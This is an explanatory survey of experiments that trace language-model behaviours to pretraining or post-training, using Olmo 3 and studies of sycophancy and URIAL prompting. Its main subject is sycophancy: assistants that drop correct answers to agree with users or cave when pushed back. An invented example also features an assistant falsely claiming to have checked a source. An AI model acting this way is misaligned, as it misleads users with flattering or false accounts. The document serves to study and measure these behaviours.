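# Experimental designs for attributing model behaviors to pretraining or post-training

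## Training stages and the attribution question

The large language models that the public uses have gone through several rounds of training, each with its own data and objective. Developers usually sort these rounds into two groups. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, using a very large body of it. Post-training then shapes the result into an assistant, or into a reasoner, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. When a finished model flatters its users, refuses a dangerous request or invents a reference, pretraining, post-training or both could be responsible, and inspecting the finished model alone will rarely settle which. The attribution question is which stage of training a given behavior comes from. Researchers investigate it experimentally by comparing models that differ in one stage and match as closely as possible in the others.

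### The stages, in Olmo 3

Most developers don't release their training data or intermediate models. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because Ai2 released the data, the code and saved copies of the models from each stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, also called weights). Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) presents five newer, small open models, but they are base models, and studying attribution requires both pretraining and post-training.

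In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a corpus, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that came next slightly more probable. For Olmo 3 the corpus ran to 5.9 trillion tokens, about 76% of them from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from program code. Ettinger and colleagues kept collections of chats and of questions with answers out of this stage, partly because such data has an outsized effect on test scores. But they ranked web pages by quality with a small classifier whose examples of good text included two collections of chatbot conversations, and they repeated the best-ranked pages up to seven times. The corpus therefore probably leans toward text that resembles a helpful answer.

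Midtraining is a late, shorter part of base-model training on selected data. In Olmo 3 it covered 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining amount, yet the 7B model's average score on math tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8 over this stage. Instructions with replies made up roughly 6% of the tokens, and about 1 billion tokens came from a set that Ai2 had built for the SFT stage of an earlier model. Roughly another 8% were thinking traces, which are long passages of reasoning written by other models. In a trial on an earlier version of the mix, leaving out both the instructions and the thinking traces lowered the base model's average score from 50.7 to 48.8. Another short stage trains the model to handle long documents, and two thirds of its tokens come from the midtraining mix.

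These stages produce the base model, the model before any post-training. The name can be misleading, because the Olmo 3 base model was trained on millions of questions with replies as well as on web text.

Given a bare question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", a base model continues the text. Depending on the kind of document the prompt resembles, it may answer, write another quiz question, list four lettered options, or produce a forum reply complaining that the question was asked recently. A model with midtraining like that of Olmo 3 should answer more readily than a base model without it. A failure to answer does not show that either model lacks the knowledge.

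Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts paired with the replies the developer wants. SFT still uses next-token prediction, but on new data. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million examples for Olmo 3 Think, the family's reasoning model. Models from other developers, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, had written many of the replies, so the model can pick up habits from outside the Olmo family at this stage. The team knew of this risk, so it filtered out replies that mentioned other developers and added 290 prompts about Olmo's own identity.

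The next stage, preference optimization, trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, with the model at the start of the stage as the reference point. The team built 200,000 pairs in which a large Qwen3 model wrote the better reply and a very small one wrote the worse. The contrast between the two replies matters. When the team continued SFT on the better replies alone, the average score of a 7B development model fell from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The same text can therefore help or harm depending on the objective, so a full description of a stage must include its objective as well as its data.

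The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains the model on its own sampled outputs, weighted according to a reward. For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies, and a checking program or another language model scores each one. A reply's weight is its reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose the model writes eight replies to a math problem and two are right. If right replies get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the average is 0.25, so each right reply has a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one has a weight of −0.25. The update makes the right replies more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

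"After RL" can also refer to more than one model. Ai2 continued its best RL run well past the first release and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. Ettinger and colleagues report that the extended run had 2,300 training steps, compared with 750 in the original. The model scored 68.8 on their safety tests after the original run and 83.6 after the extended one, although the base model was the same.

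### Checkpoints, lineages and chat templates

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Examples include Olmo 3 7B at the end of pretraining, before midtraining, and the 32B reasoner at RL step 750. Researchers can run the same test on two checkpoints of the same model to see what changed between them.

A lineage is the chain of checkpoints from one base model to one released model, and it can include unexpected stages. Olmo 3 Instruct answers without visible reasoning, but its SFT started from the SFT checkpoint of the family's reasoning model because this gave better scores (3.3 points on average in a 7B trial). Its lineage therefore runs from the base model through the reasoning model's SFT to its own SFT, DPO and RL. Comparing only the base model with Olmo 3 Instruct, and attributing the whole difference to Instruct's own training data, would overlook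 more than two million reasoning examples.

A chat template is the layout, including special tokens, used to format conversations for a post-trained model. Typically one token opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a third opens the assistant's. Each is a single entry in the vocabulary, and a model can't use it properly without having been trained on it. When Ettinger and colleagues included these tokens in the chat data for short midtraining runs, the score on GSM8K, a test of school-level math problems, dropped from 49.43 to 0. With the same layout in ordinary text, it was 46.02. The model could still do arithmetic, but it wrote the special tokens into its output, and the score fell mostly because this disrupted the program that extracts the answers. The team removed both the template and the special tokens from midtraining and introduced the tokens during SFT.

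In attribution experiments, it is often difficult to find a prompt that works for both the base model and the post-trained model. The base model may be unable to interpret a prompt written for the post-trained model, while a bare document that suits the base model may lack the cues the assistant relies on. Experimenters need a matched prompt, one that gives both models the same information and task in a form each can use.

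### The question in symbols

Let B(P, T, c) be the rate of a behavior in a model with pretraining P and post-training T under prompt c. A rate of 0.30 means that the behavior occurs in 30 of 100 sampled replies, in the long run. P covers everything up to the base model, midtraining included. T covers everything after it, and "none" in its place denotes the base model itself. Two differences then express the two halves of the question:

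- post-training effect = B(P, T, c) − B(P, none, c)
- pretraining effect = B(P1, T, c) − B(P2, T, c)

The first design compares one base model with and without post-training. The second applies the same post-training to two different base models.

The two definitions differ because post-training has a natural baseline and pretraining doesn't. A model without post-training still works, so we can compare models with and without it. A network that skipped pretraining would output noise, so we can only measure the effect of pretraining relative to some other pretraining, P2. The claim "pretraining caused this" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies P2. P2 might be another company's entire corpus or the same corpus without one kind of document, and the answer can depend on which we choose.

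They also differ in how much compute they need. On a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, Ettinger and colleagues took about 47 days to produce the 32B base model and about 9 to post-train its first reasoner. Many laboratories have enough compute to run a second T, but few have enough to run a second P at full scale.

Equal differences between rates don't always represent equal changes in behavior. A rise from 2% to 5% more than doubles the frequency of a rare behavior, while a rise from 50% to 53% is barely noticeable. Many experiments therefore use log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. The rise from 2% to 5% moves the log-odds from ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ −3.89 to ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ −2.94, an increase of 0.95. The rise from 50% to 53% moves them from 0 to only 0.12. Log-odds can also compare two options. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.3,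 the log-odds of yes over no are ln(0.6/0.3), about 0.69. This form is useful with base models, which often assign some probability to other continuations.

### Three claims about one behavior

People discussing attribution often conflate three claims: that the base model can produce a behavior, that it usually does, and that pretraining caused the behavior. A hypothetical example illustrates the differences. Suppose that a released assistant, when asked to verify a fact, claims in 30% of its replies to have checked a source it never opened. Its base model is P1. Suppose also that someone has trained a second base model, P2, on a different corpus and given it the same post-training. All the rates below are invented and refer to the same matched prompt.

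| What is going on | Base P1 | Released P1 | Base P2 | Released P2 | Post-training effect on P1 | Pretraining effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post-training creates the habit in either model | 2% | 30% | 2% | 30% | +28 points | 0 |
| The post-training brings out the habit mainly with P1's corpus | 2% | 30% | 2% | 5% | +28 points | +25 points |
| The post-training overrides what the corpora taught | 60% | 30% | 10% | 30% | −30 points | 0 |

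"The base model can do it" is true of P1 in every row, since any rate above zero is enough. This is a weak claim, and a small test can easily miss the behavior. Ten samples from a model with a rate of 2% would contain no instance about four times in five. "The base model usually does it" is true of P1 only where the base rate is 60%. Even a tendency that strong does not prove that the released model's tendency comes from it. In that row, the pretraining effect on the released model is zero, because post-training brings both models to 30% regardless of their earlier rates.

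The first two rows have the same rate for P1's base model and the same rate for its released version. A researcher with access only to P1 could sample both checkpoints any number of times and still not know whether a different corpus would have made a difference. Only the released version of P2 distinguishes the two cases, since P2's base model has a rate of 2% in both. When the size of one factor's effect depends on the other factor in this way, statisticians call it an interaction.

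The third claim is thus the hardest to establish, and it requires a different kind of experiment, one that changes the corpus and holds T constant. The other two claims can still be useful. If the base model already shows the behavior under a fair prompt, then post-training did not introduce it from nothing, and for some purposes this is all one needs to know.

For AI safety, knowing which stage produced a behavior helps predict whether good conduct would survive a change of post-training. Developers revise their post-training recipes between releases, and anyone who has a copy of open weights can train them further. If a model's honesty depends on one particular recipe, its rate of honesty under that recipe is a poor guide to its rate under the next. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, knowledge and abilities come from pretraining, and alignment tuning mostly selects a format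 and style, but a claim about abilities doesn't establish where a model's conduct comes from. Attribution also helps developers decide which stage to change. If a fault persists under every recipe anyone has tried, they have reason to look at the pretraining corpus, though changing it requires a new pretraining run. If the fault first appears during preference optimization, new preference pairs may be enough to fix it.

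## The dispute over sycophancy in base models

The simplest attribution experiment is to give the same test to a base model and its post-trained version, and attribute the difference in scores to post-training. Several groups have used it to study sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's stated view or to drop a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Some found strong sycophancy in base models and others found almost none, sometimes in the same models.

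### The first measurements

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models of several sizes after different amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward based on people's preferences between replies. Each prompt began with a short biography in which a user introduced herself and gave an opinion, for instance that research on text generation was going well. The prompt ended with a question and two possible answers, one of which agreed with her. Agreement with the user rose steeply with model size but hardly depended on the number of RLHF steps, and the large models already tended to agree before any RLHF. Perez and colleagues thought this unsurprising, because people with similar views often talk to each other online and the pretraining corpus includes their conversations.

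The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist found the result odd, because a base model has no information about the "Assistant" in the prompt and so no clear reason to predict that this character would agree so strongly with the user. In a quick check on a few hundred of the questions about language research, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 49%, where 50% is chance, and text-davinci-003, an assistant trained with RL, scored 93%. The better baseline for that assistant is code-davinci-002, the base model it was derived from, which scored 57%. In a more careful rerun, *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (2023), davinci scored 53.7% and scores did not rise with model size. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied that the base version of GPT-4, which was not publicly available, scored 56.7% on 1,000 questions.

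The discussion that followed ruled out some technical explanations. Perez and colleagues had counted the questions on which the agreeing option was more probable, whereas nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. A model that gives the agreeing option a 55% probability on every question would score 100% by the count but only 55% by the average. When nostalgebraist used the count instead, however, the results were much the same. Anthropic's prompts had also ended with the first words of a reply, "I believe the best answer is", which the rerun had left out. Restoring these words changed davinci's score from 53.7% to 56.7%, and that of davinci-002, a newer base model, from 53.5% to 52.6%.

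A more serious suspicion was that the model with "zero RLHF steps" was not a base model. In an earlier Anthropic recipe, RLHF started from a model already trained to imitate how it behaved when prompted with fourteen conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. Such a model would be a lightly tuned assistant even at zero steps, and its sycophancy would be weak evidence about pretraining. Perez answered that the study had not used this extra training, so the difference between the two companies' base models remained unexplained. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in the base models of a third company, Google. Its PaLM models were sycophantic from 62 billion parameters upward, and more so after instruction tuning.

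### How the prompt format enters the score

Perez conceded that his team had tried only one basic prompt on the base models, and that other prompts might give different results. The prompt's format matters because it changes what a base model has to predict.

No single prompt format is neutral for both base and post-trained models. Suppose an experimenter puts the sentence "I think the answer is B" before a quiz question. In plain text, a base model treats the sentence as part of the document it is continuing and as evidence about the answer, since people who write such things are often right. If the experimenter adds speaker labels such as "Human" and "Assistant", the model has to predict how a character called Assistant would reply, so its sycophancy score depends on the assistants that appear in its training corpus. A chat template replaces the labels with special tokens, which the post-trained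 model has learned but the base model may not have.

Many experimenters therefore test each model in its native format, the base in plain text and the assistant in its template. In the notation introduced earlier, the difference they obtain has two parts:

B(P, T, chat) − B(P, none, plain) = [B(P, T, chat) − B(P, none, chat)] + [B(P, none, chat) − B(P, none, plain)]

The first bracketed term is the effect of post-training under the chat template. The second is the effect of the template on the base model alone, which is unrelated to post-training. Testing both models in the template removes the second term, but the first is then hard to interpret if the base model can't process the template.

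*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this problem by running every model in both formats. It tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from five lineages built on four base models: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1 (the base for both Meta's own assistant and Ai2's Tülu-3), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. On multiple-choice questions with a one-sentence suggestion, the template neither created nor removed the behavior, but it did change the details. Mistral's assistant preferred its own answer by 5 to 8 logits (units of log-odds) in plain text and by 14 to 16 in its template. OLMo-2's base model gave the user's opinion more weight than a professor's without speaker labels, and less weight with them.

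Testing both models in every format at least shows whether the sign of the difference between them stays the same. It also helps to check, before adding any suggestion, that each model answers the bare question in a readable form and about as well as its knowledge allows. Yao and colleagues let the models continue writing and compared the written letter with the most probable one. The two agreed in at least 98.5% of cases, except for Mistral's base model, which wrote no letter up to a tenth of the time on the four-option sets, and Qwen2.5's base model on one dataset.

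### Gap, push and flip

Even with a fair prompt, the rate at which answers change mixes two quantities: how far the suggestion moved the model, and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. Yao and colleagues separate them. For each question they read the probabilities of the option letters twice, once without and once with a suggestion s that names an option x. Let â be the model's answer to the bare question, p₀ its probabilities there, and p its probabilities under the suggestion. Then

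- gap₀ = log p₀(â) − log p₀(x)
- gap(s) = log p(â | s) − log p(x | s)
- push = gap₀ − gap(s)

The gap is the lead of the model's original answer over the suggested answer, x, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A flip occurs when x becomes the most probable option. A flip requires a push at least as large as the initial gap, gap₀, but a push that large doesn't guarantee a flip. With four options, a model that first chose B may switch to A after C is suggested, even though C has overtaken B.

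Here is an invented example with two options. The percentages are the probability of the correct answer.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lead on the bare question | 1.0 (73%) | 4.0 (98%) |
| Push from the suggestion | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Lead under the suggestion | −0.5 (38%) | 1.0 (73%) |
| Flip? | Yes | No |

The post-trained model moved twice as far and kept its answer. Someone who counts flips would call it the more robust of the two.

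The real models behaved similarly. Post-training multiplied the median lead by two to twenty, depending on lineage and dataset, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, changed by only a few points. Within one checkpoint, the push from "I think the answer is X" varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, whereas the lead varied several-fold, so flip rates mostly tracked the lead. Yao and colleagues controlled for this by sorting each model's correct answers into five groups by gap₀ and comparing models at equal leads. Size made little difference to how firmly base models held their answers, and Llama-3.1's 70B base model held its answers less firmly than the 8B assistant. The push did not shrink with size either.

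### Deference in the prompt, capitulation in conversation

The suggestions in this experiment came from 40 templates that varied the speaker, the speaker's reliability and the strength of the claim. Yao and colleagues ranked the templates by how much they moved the model on average, and they call this ranking a ladder. They took ten comparisons from it, such as whether a professor's claim moves the model more than a claim from a stranger who is almost always wrong. The direction agreed between each base model and its released descendants in 196 of 200 cases across four datasets. Yao and colleagues conclude from this that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

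There is good evidence that post-trained models inherit their ranking of sources from the base models, although the ten comparisons are a selection and post-training reordered the middle of the ranking. "Deference" may be too strong a word for what the base models do. The sentence "One of the listed options is X", which doesn't endorse X, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim, so much of that effect is a response to the letter merely appearing. Compared with this neutral sentence, a claim from a professor or the user added about one logit in the base models, and a claim from the unreliable stranger added roughly nothing. Post-training increased the added effect of the professor and the user to two to four logits in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama-3.1 models.

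In the second half of the experiment, the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", giving no reason and suggesting no other answer. On MMLU, the base models abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers in almost every firmness group, and almost none in the firmest. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned more than its base model at every level of firmness. The released assistants abandoned over half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. When the user instead replied "I think the answer is X", post-trained models switched on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence was in the original prompt. For most of these models, how firmly they had held the answer made little difference.

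Yao and colleagues attribute capitulation in conversation to post-training, and argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured different behaviors. Perez's biographies put the user's view in the prompt, and base models do respond to it there, while studies of assistants often test whether the model gives in when the user pushes back. This difference explains much of the disagreement in the literature, but it doesn't settle the first dispute, because nostalgebraist used the same kind of question as Perez and still found OpenAI's base models close to chance.

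The result on conversation also comes from fewer base models and is harder to interpret. It excludes OLMo-2's base model, which stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, and the remaining three were all tested inside a chat template. A base model can keep its answer by copying the letter already in the transcript, without taking the objection into account. Llama-3.1's base model changed about half of its correct answers when the user named an alternative, and on one dataset with two options the base models also changed answers after the bare objection. Tracing how the tendency develops between SFT, preference optimization and release requires stage-by-stage studies.

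### Firmness and the choice of unit

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, independently reached a similar decomposition and applied it to 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question had one correct and one plausible wrong answer, and the prompts endorsed the wrong one using eight kinds of pressure, including an unsure user, an expert and a bribe. Five control conditions, which described the user or hinted at a reward without endorsing an answer, changed fewer than 1% of answers, so the endorsement itself caused the models to switch answers under pressure.

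To compare base and post-trained models, De Marez and colleagues kept only the questions that both models in a pair answered correctly without pressure. Post-training lowered the flip rate on these questions from 23.3% to 16.3%. It increased the median lead of the correct answer by 10.75 logits, but pressure also shifted the post-trained models more, by a median of 2.67 logits. On these numbers, post-training makes a model less likely to flip, even though pressure, if anything, shifts it more.

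The second half of that statement depends on the unit of measurement. If post-training only multiplied every logit by four, the lead and the push would both grow fourfold and no answer would change. In the invented example above, the lead grew fourfold but the push only twofold, so the post-trained model moved half as far as the base model relative to its own lead. De Marez and colleagues therefore divided each model's shifts by the spread of its own leads, which was 3.9 times wider after post-training. The gain in firmness was still large, at 1.10 standard deviations. The difference in sensitivity shrank to 0.15 in favor of the post-trained models, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.49 when they allowed for the choice of models, so they found no reliable difference in how easily pressure moves the two kinds of model.

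The same caution applies to the finding that post-training widens the gaps between sources, since some of the widening may be a change of scale. The ranking of sources within one model doesn't depend on scale, so it is the safer result.

The averages also don't show that the effect reversed in some models. Post-training made the model more robust under its most damaging kind of pressure in 17 of 23 matched pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. When post-training made a small model less robust, the decline was usually large, so a study of small models alone could have concluded that post-training causes sycophancy. The paired comparison also used only 87 questions, and the seven-point drop in flips is not reliable when the model pairs, rather than the questions, are treated as the sample.

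### The case for a post-training origin

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that alignment tuning largely shapes susceptibility to misleading cues. They tested seven kinds of cue on five model families, four of which Yao and colleagues also used. The cues included a suggested answer, an irrelevant argument, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fabricated earlier turn in which the assistant had already chosen the wrong option. Each pair of prompts had one version with the cue and one without. A pair counted as flipped if the model was right without the cue but chose the cue's target with it, and as resisted if the model was right both times. In four of the five families, the number of pairs the base model flipped on was only 0.2% to 3.9% of the number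 for its assistant.

Those percentages compare counts, and the base models had far fewer pairs that could count at all. Dividing the flipped pairs by all flipped and resisted pairs in Gupta and colleagues' data gives these rates:

| Family | Pairs, base | Pairs, assistant | Flip rate, base | Flip rate, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,173 | 12,686 | 0.3% | 46.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,987 | 16,458 | 1.6% | 31.7% |
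| Mistral-7B | 1,437 | 11,290 | 6.6% | 49.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3,707 | 11,046 | 7.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,248 | 15,583 | 54.4% | 23.6% |

The contrast remains in four model families, though for Mistral and OLMo-2 it is much smaller than it appears from the counts. Firmness can't explain the contrast, because firmer assistants should flip less than their base models when the cue is in the prompt, as both other studies found, but here the assistants flip far more.

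The prompt format is a more likely cause. Gupta and colleagues gave each base model and its assistant byte-identical prompts, but the base models were less able to use them. On MMLU questions with a suggested answer, Llama-3.1's base model had 159 usable pairs and its assistant had 971. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain this gap, because when Yao and colleagues tested the same two models, each in its native format, the base model answered 64% of MMLU questions correctly and the assistant 67%. OLMo-2's base model had no usable pairs for the cue with a misleading argument. Gupta and colleagues explain that base models without an instruction template rarely give a readable answer letter on that cue.

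Under these conditions, a low flip rate is weak evidence that a model isn't sycophantic. A model that always ranked A first would answer about a quarter of four-option questions correctly and never flip. It is unclear from the published counts whether the base models did this. Qwen2.5's base model kept by far the largest share of usable pairs. It was also the one that followed the cues, and it did so more often than its assistant did. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it, which may have taught the base model to handle such prompts or to follow the cues in them.

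Gupta and colleagues also looked for evidence inside the models that doesn't depend on which letter the base model chooses. They fed the base model the prompts on which the assistant had flipped or resisted, and looked for a direction in its activations (a vector that tracks a property) that separates the two groups. Because some questions are harder than others, they repeated the test without the cues and subtracted that result. They measured separation by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped prompt scores higher on the direction than a resisted one, with 0.5 for guessing. Leaving out Qwen2.5, the cue added 0.17 to AUROC for suggested answers and only 0.03 on average for five other kinds of cue. In the assistants, the corresponding directions beat random ones by 0.20 to 0.31 on average.

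However, the labels in this test come from the assistant. If a suggestion moved the base model by the same amount on every question, the base model's activations would not distinguish the questions where the assistant flips from those where it resists, even though the base model would be responding every time. This may be the case, since Yao and colleagues measured a nearly uniform shift. The suggested answer, which is the cue most similar to those in the other two studies, also leaves the largest trace in the base models. Post-training remains a plausible origin for the effects of misleading examples and fabricated turns, which neither of those studies tested. Testing this properly would require a format in which the base models answer the questions about as well as their assistants do when no cue is present.

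## Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

An experimenter can make a base model easier to test by putting worked examples in its prompt. Through in-context learning, language models can pick up a task from such examples with no change to their weights. If the prompt contains several questions with good answers, another good answer becomes a likely continuation after a new question. If a base model performs as well as its tuned version with such a prompt, the behavior would seem not to require post-training.

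### The URIAL prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, wrote a prompt of this kind called URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"). They use the same 1,011-token prompt for every question. It begins by describing a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, which should be helpful, honest and engaging, and may decline controversial topics. Lin and colleagues adapted this opening from the system prompt (the standing instructions) of Llama-2-chat, Meta's assistant.

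Three questions with answers follow. One asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer is a refusal that suggests talking to someone. Another asks the model to play a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the third asks for common types of renewable energy. The last two answers begin with a greeting, give a numbered list and end by inviting more questions. The user's question comes after these examples, and the base model continues from there.

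Lin and colleagues compared three base models with assistants tuned from them, using 800 ordinary prompts and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 rated the ordinary replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the safety of the rest. Every model used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. These are the averages over the six ratings:

| Base model | Base, question only | Base with URIAL | Developer's assistant |
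|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

Model judges rated two of the three base models, prompted with URIAL, above their assistants. These judges may favor the polished style that URIAL demonstrates, but people who compared replies to 100 of the prompts reached similar conclusions. They rated 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama-2-70B pairs as ties, and in the remaining pairs they preferred the URIAL reply about twice as often as the assistant's.

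The style of the examples seems to matter more than their topics. With plainly written examples and no system prompt, Llama-2-7B scored 3.18. Retrieving examples similar to each question, from a pool of 800,000, raised this to 3.72, still well below URIAL's score. A different set of three examples gave Mistral almost the same score as the original set, 4.64.

### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

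Lin and colleagues designed URIAL after comparing base and tuned models token by token. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The tuned model writes a complete reply with greedy decoding.
2. At each position, the base model receives the question and the tuned model's reply up to that point.
3. The experimenter finds where the tuned model's next token ranks among the base model's predictions.
4. The position counts as unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

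For example, Llama-2-chat wrote that the creators of Superman were "two American comic book artists and writers". After the word "book", the base model gave "writers" a probability of 58%, the fragment "cre" 16% and "artists" 13%. The tuned model's choice, "artists", ranks third in the base model's predictions, so the position is marginal. The tuned model gave "artists" only a slightly higher probability (48%) than "writers" (45%).

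For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The shifted share was similarly low for two other pairs of models. Shifted tokens were mostly stylistic or cautionary words, such as "Thank", "Hello", "However", "cannot" and "sorry", while words that carry facts were mostly unshifted. The models' predictions also matched more often later in the reply. Lin and colleagues took these results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which the earlier LIMA study had proposed.

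However, the base model did not write these replies. At every position it read the tuned model's text and predicted the next token. A prefix such as "Thank you for asking! The" makes it clear that a polite answer is underway, but the base model might not have begun one itself. If the models disagree at 22.3% of positions and these are spread evenly, a base model that decodes greedily would reproduce only about 3.5 tokens on average before departing from the tuned reply. From then on it would be continuing a different text, and we can't tell from the token ranks whether that text would contain an equally good answer.

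*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly interprets the growing agreement as the longer context making up for the mismatch between the two models. Lin and colleagues also gave the tuned model its official template and the base model a plain one. In their Superman example, only the tuned model had a system prompt about safety. Some of the shift toward words like "cannot" may therefore come from the prompt instead of the tuning.

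The share of shifted tokens also depends on the training method. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same categories to reasoning and math tests. SFT left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%, whereas GRPO, a form of RL, left 95.1% unshifted and shifted 0.2%. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also measured smaller changes in token probabilities after RL than after SFT. Smaller changes are to be expected from RL because it reinforces replies that the model itself sampled.

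But a small share of shifted tokens can have a large effect. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, exchanged tokens between Qwen2.5-32B and RL-trained versions of it. The base model wrote solutions to competition math problems, and wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a threshold, the team sampled the next token from the RL model. With one RL recipe, replacing about 4% of the tokens raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the level of the RL model. Conversely, inserting the base model's choices at 5% of positions in the RL model's solutions lowered accuracy to about 8%. Many of the exchanged tokens would look interchangeable to a human reader.

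The same experiment casts doubt on the three categories. Where the models' predictions clearly diverged, the RL model's preferred token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, so Lin and colleagues' method would count these cases as unshifted or marginal. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the rank analysis on other model families and found that disagreement rises where the base model is uncertain. At these positions, small changes in probability can easily change the course of a reply.

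### A harder test for the prompt

URIAL did less well on other base models and a different test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared nine base models under URIAL with their official assistants. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on which GPT-4 scores the replies from 1 to 10. The assistant had the higher average in all nine pairs. Six of the pairs are shown here:

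| Base model | First question, URIAL | First question, assistant | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

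URIAL did better on the first question only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Lin and colleagues had both used in their own study. The gap is much wider for the Llama-3 models. A newer assistant may have had more elaborate post-training, so this doesn't necessarily mean its base model is harder to prompt.

The most puzzling results are for GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI let the team use. In math it scored 5.98 with URIAL, not far below GPT-4's 6.80. In the humanities it scored 5.93 to GPT-4's 9.95, although the far weaker Llama-2-7B reached 8.08 with the same prompt. Each category has only about ten questions, but the prompt probably failed to bring out knowledge that GPT-4-Base had.

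The prompt caused part of the failure on follow-up questions, because each of URIAL's examples stops after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples and labeling the two groups raised it to 6.71, which closed more than half of the original gap to the assistant's 7.73.

Zhao and colleagues also added more single-turn examples from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 instructions with answers. Scores on the first question improved up to roughly 10 to 30 examples and then leveled off, while scores on follow-ups got worse. It worked better to try 100 candidates as a fourth example, keep the one with the best score, and repeat the search for a fifth and a sixth. Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score rose from 6.95 to 7.61 with one added example and to 7.81 with three, compared with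 8.27 for its assistant version. Some of this gain is overfitting, because the search used MT-Bench itself. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test that compares replies with GPT-4-Turbo's, the same additions raised the model's win rate only from 7.3% to between 8.2% and 8.6%.

Decoding settings mattered as much as the examples. With greedy decoding and a penalty on repeated tokens, Mistral-7B-v0.2's base model scored 6.61 on the first question without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Without examples, the base model's score varied with the decoding settings, while the assistant's stayed about the same. An experimenter who samples both models at the same high temperature (a setting that makes less probable tokens more likely) may therefore underestimate the base model.

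### Lower bounds and borrowed information

In the notation introduced earlier, each prompt c gives one value of B(P, none, c). The highest value found so far is a lower bound on what the base model can do under the best possible prompt. A successful prompt can raise this bound, but a failed one doesn't lower it, because a better prompt may exist. For example, in *RIDE* (2025), the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.1 outperformed its assistant version on three datasets when its prompt contained examples chosen and restyled according to explicit principles.

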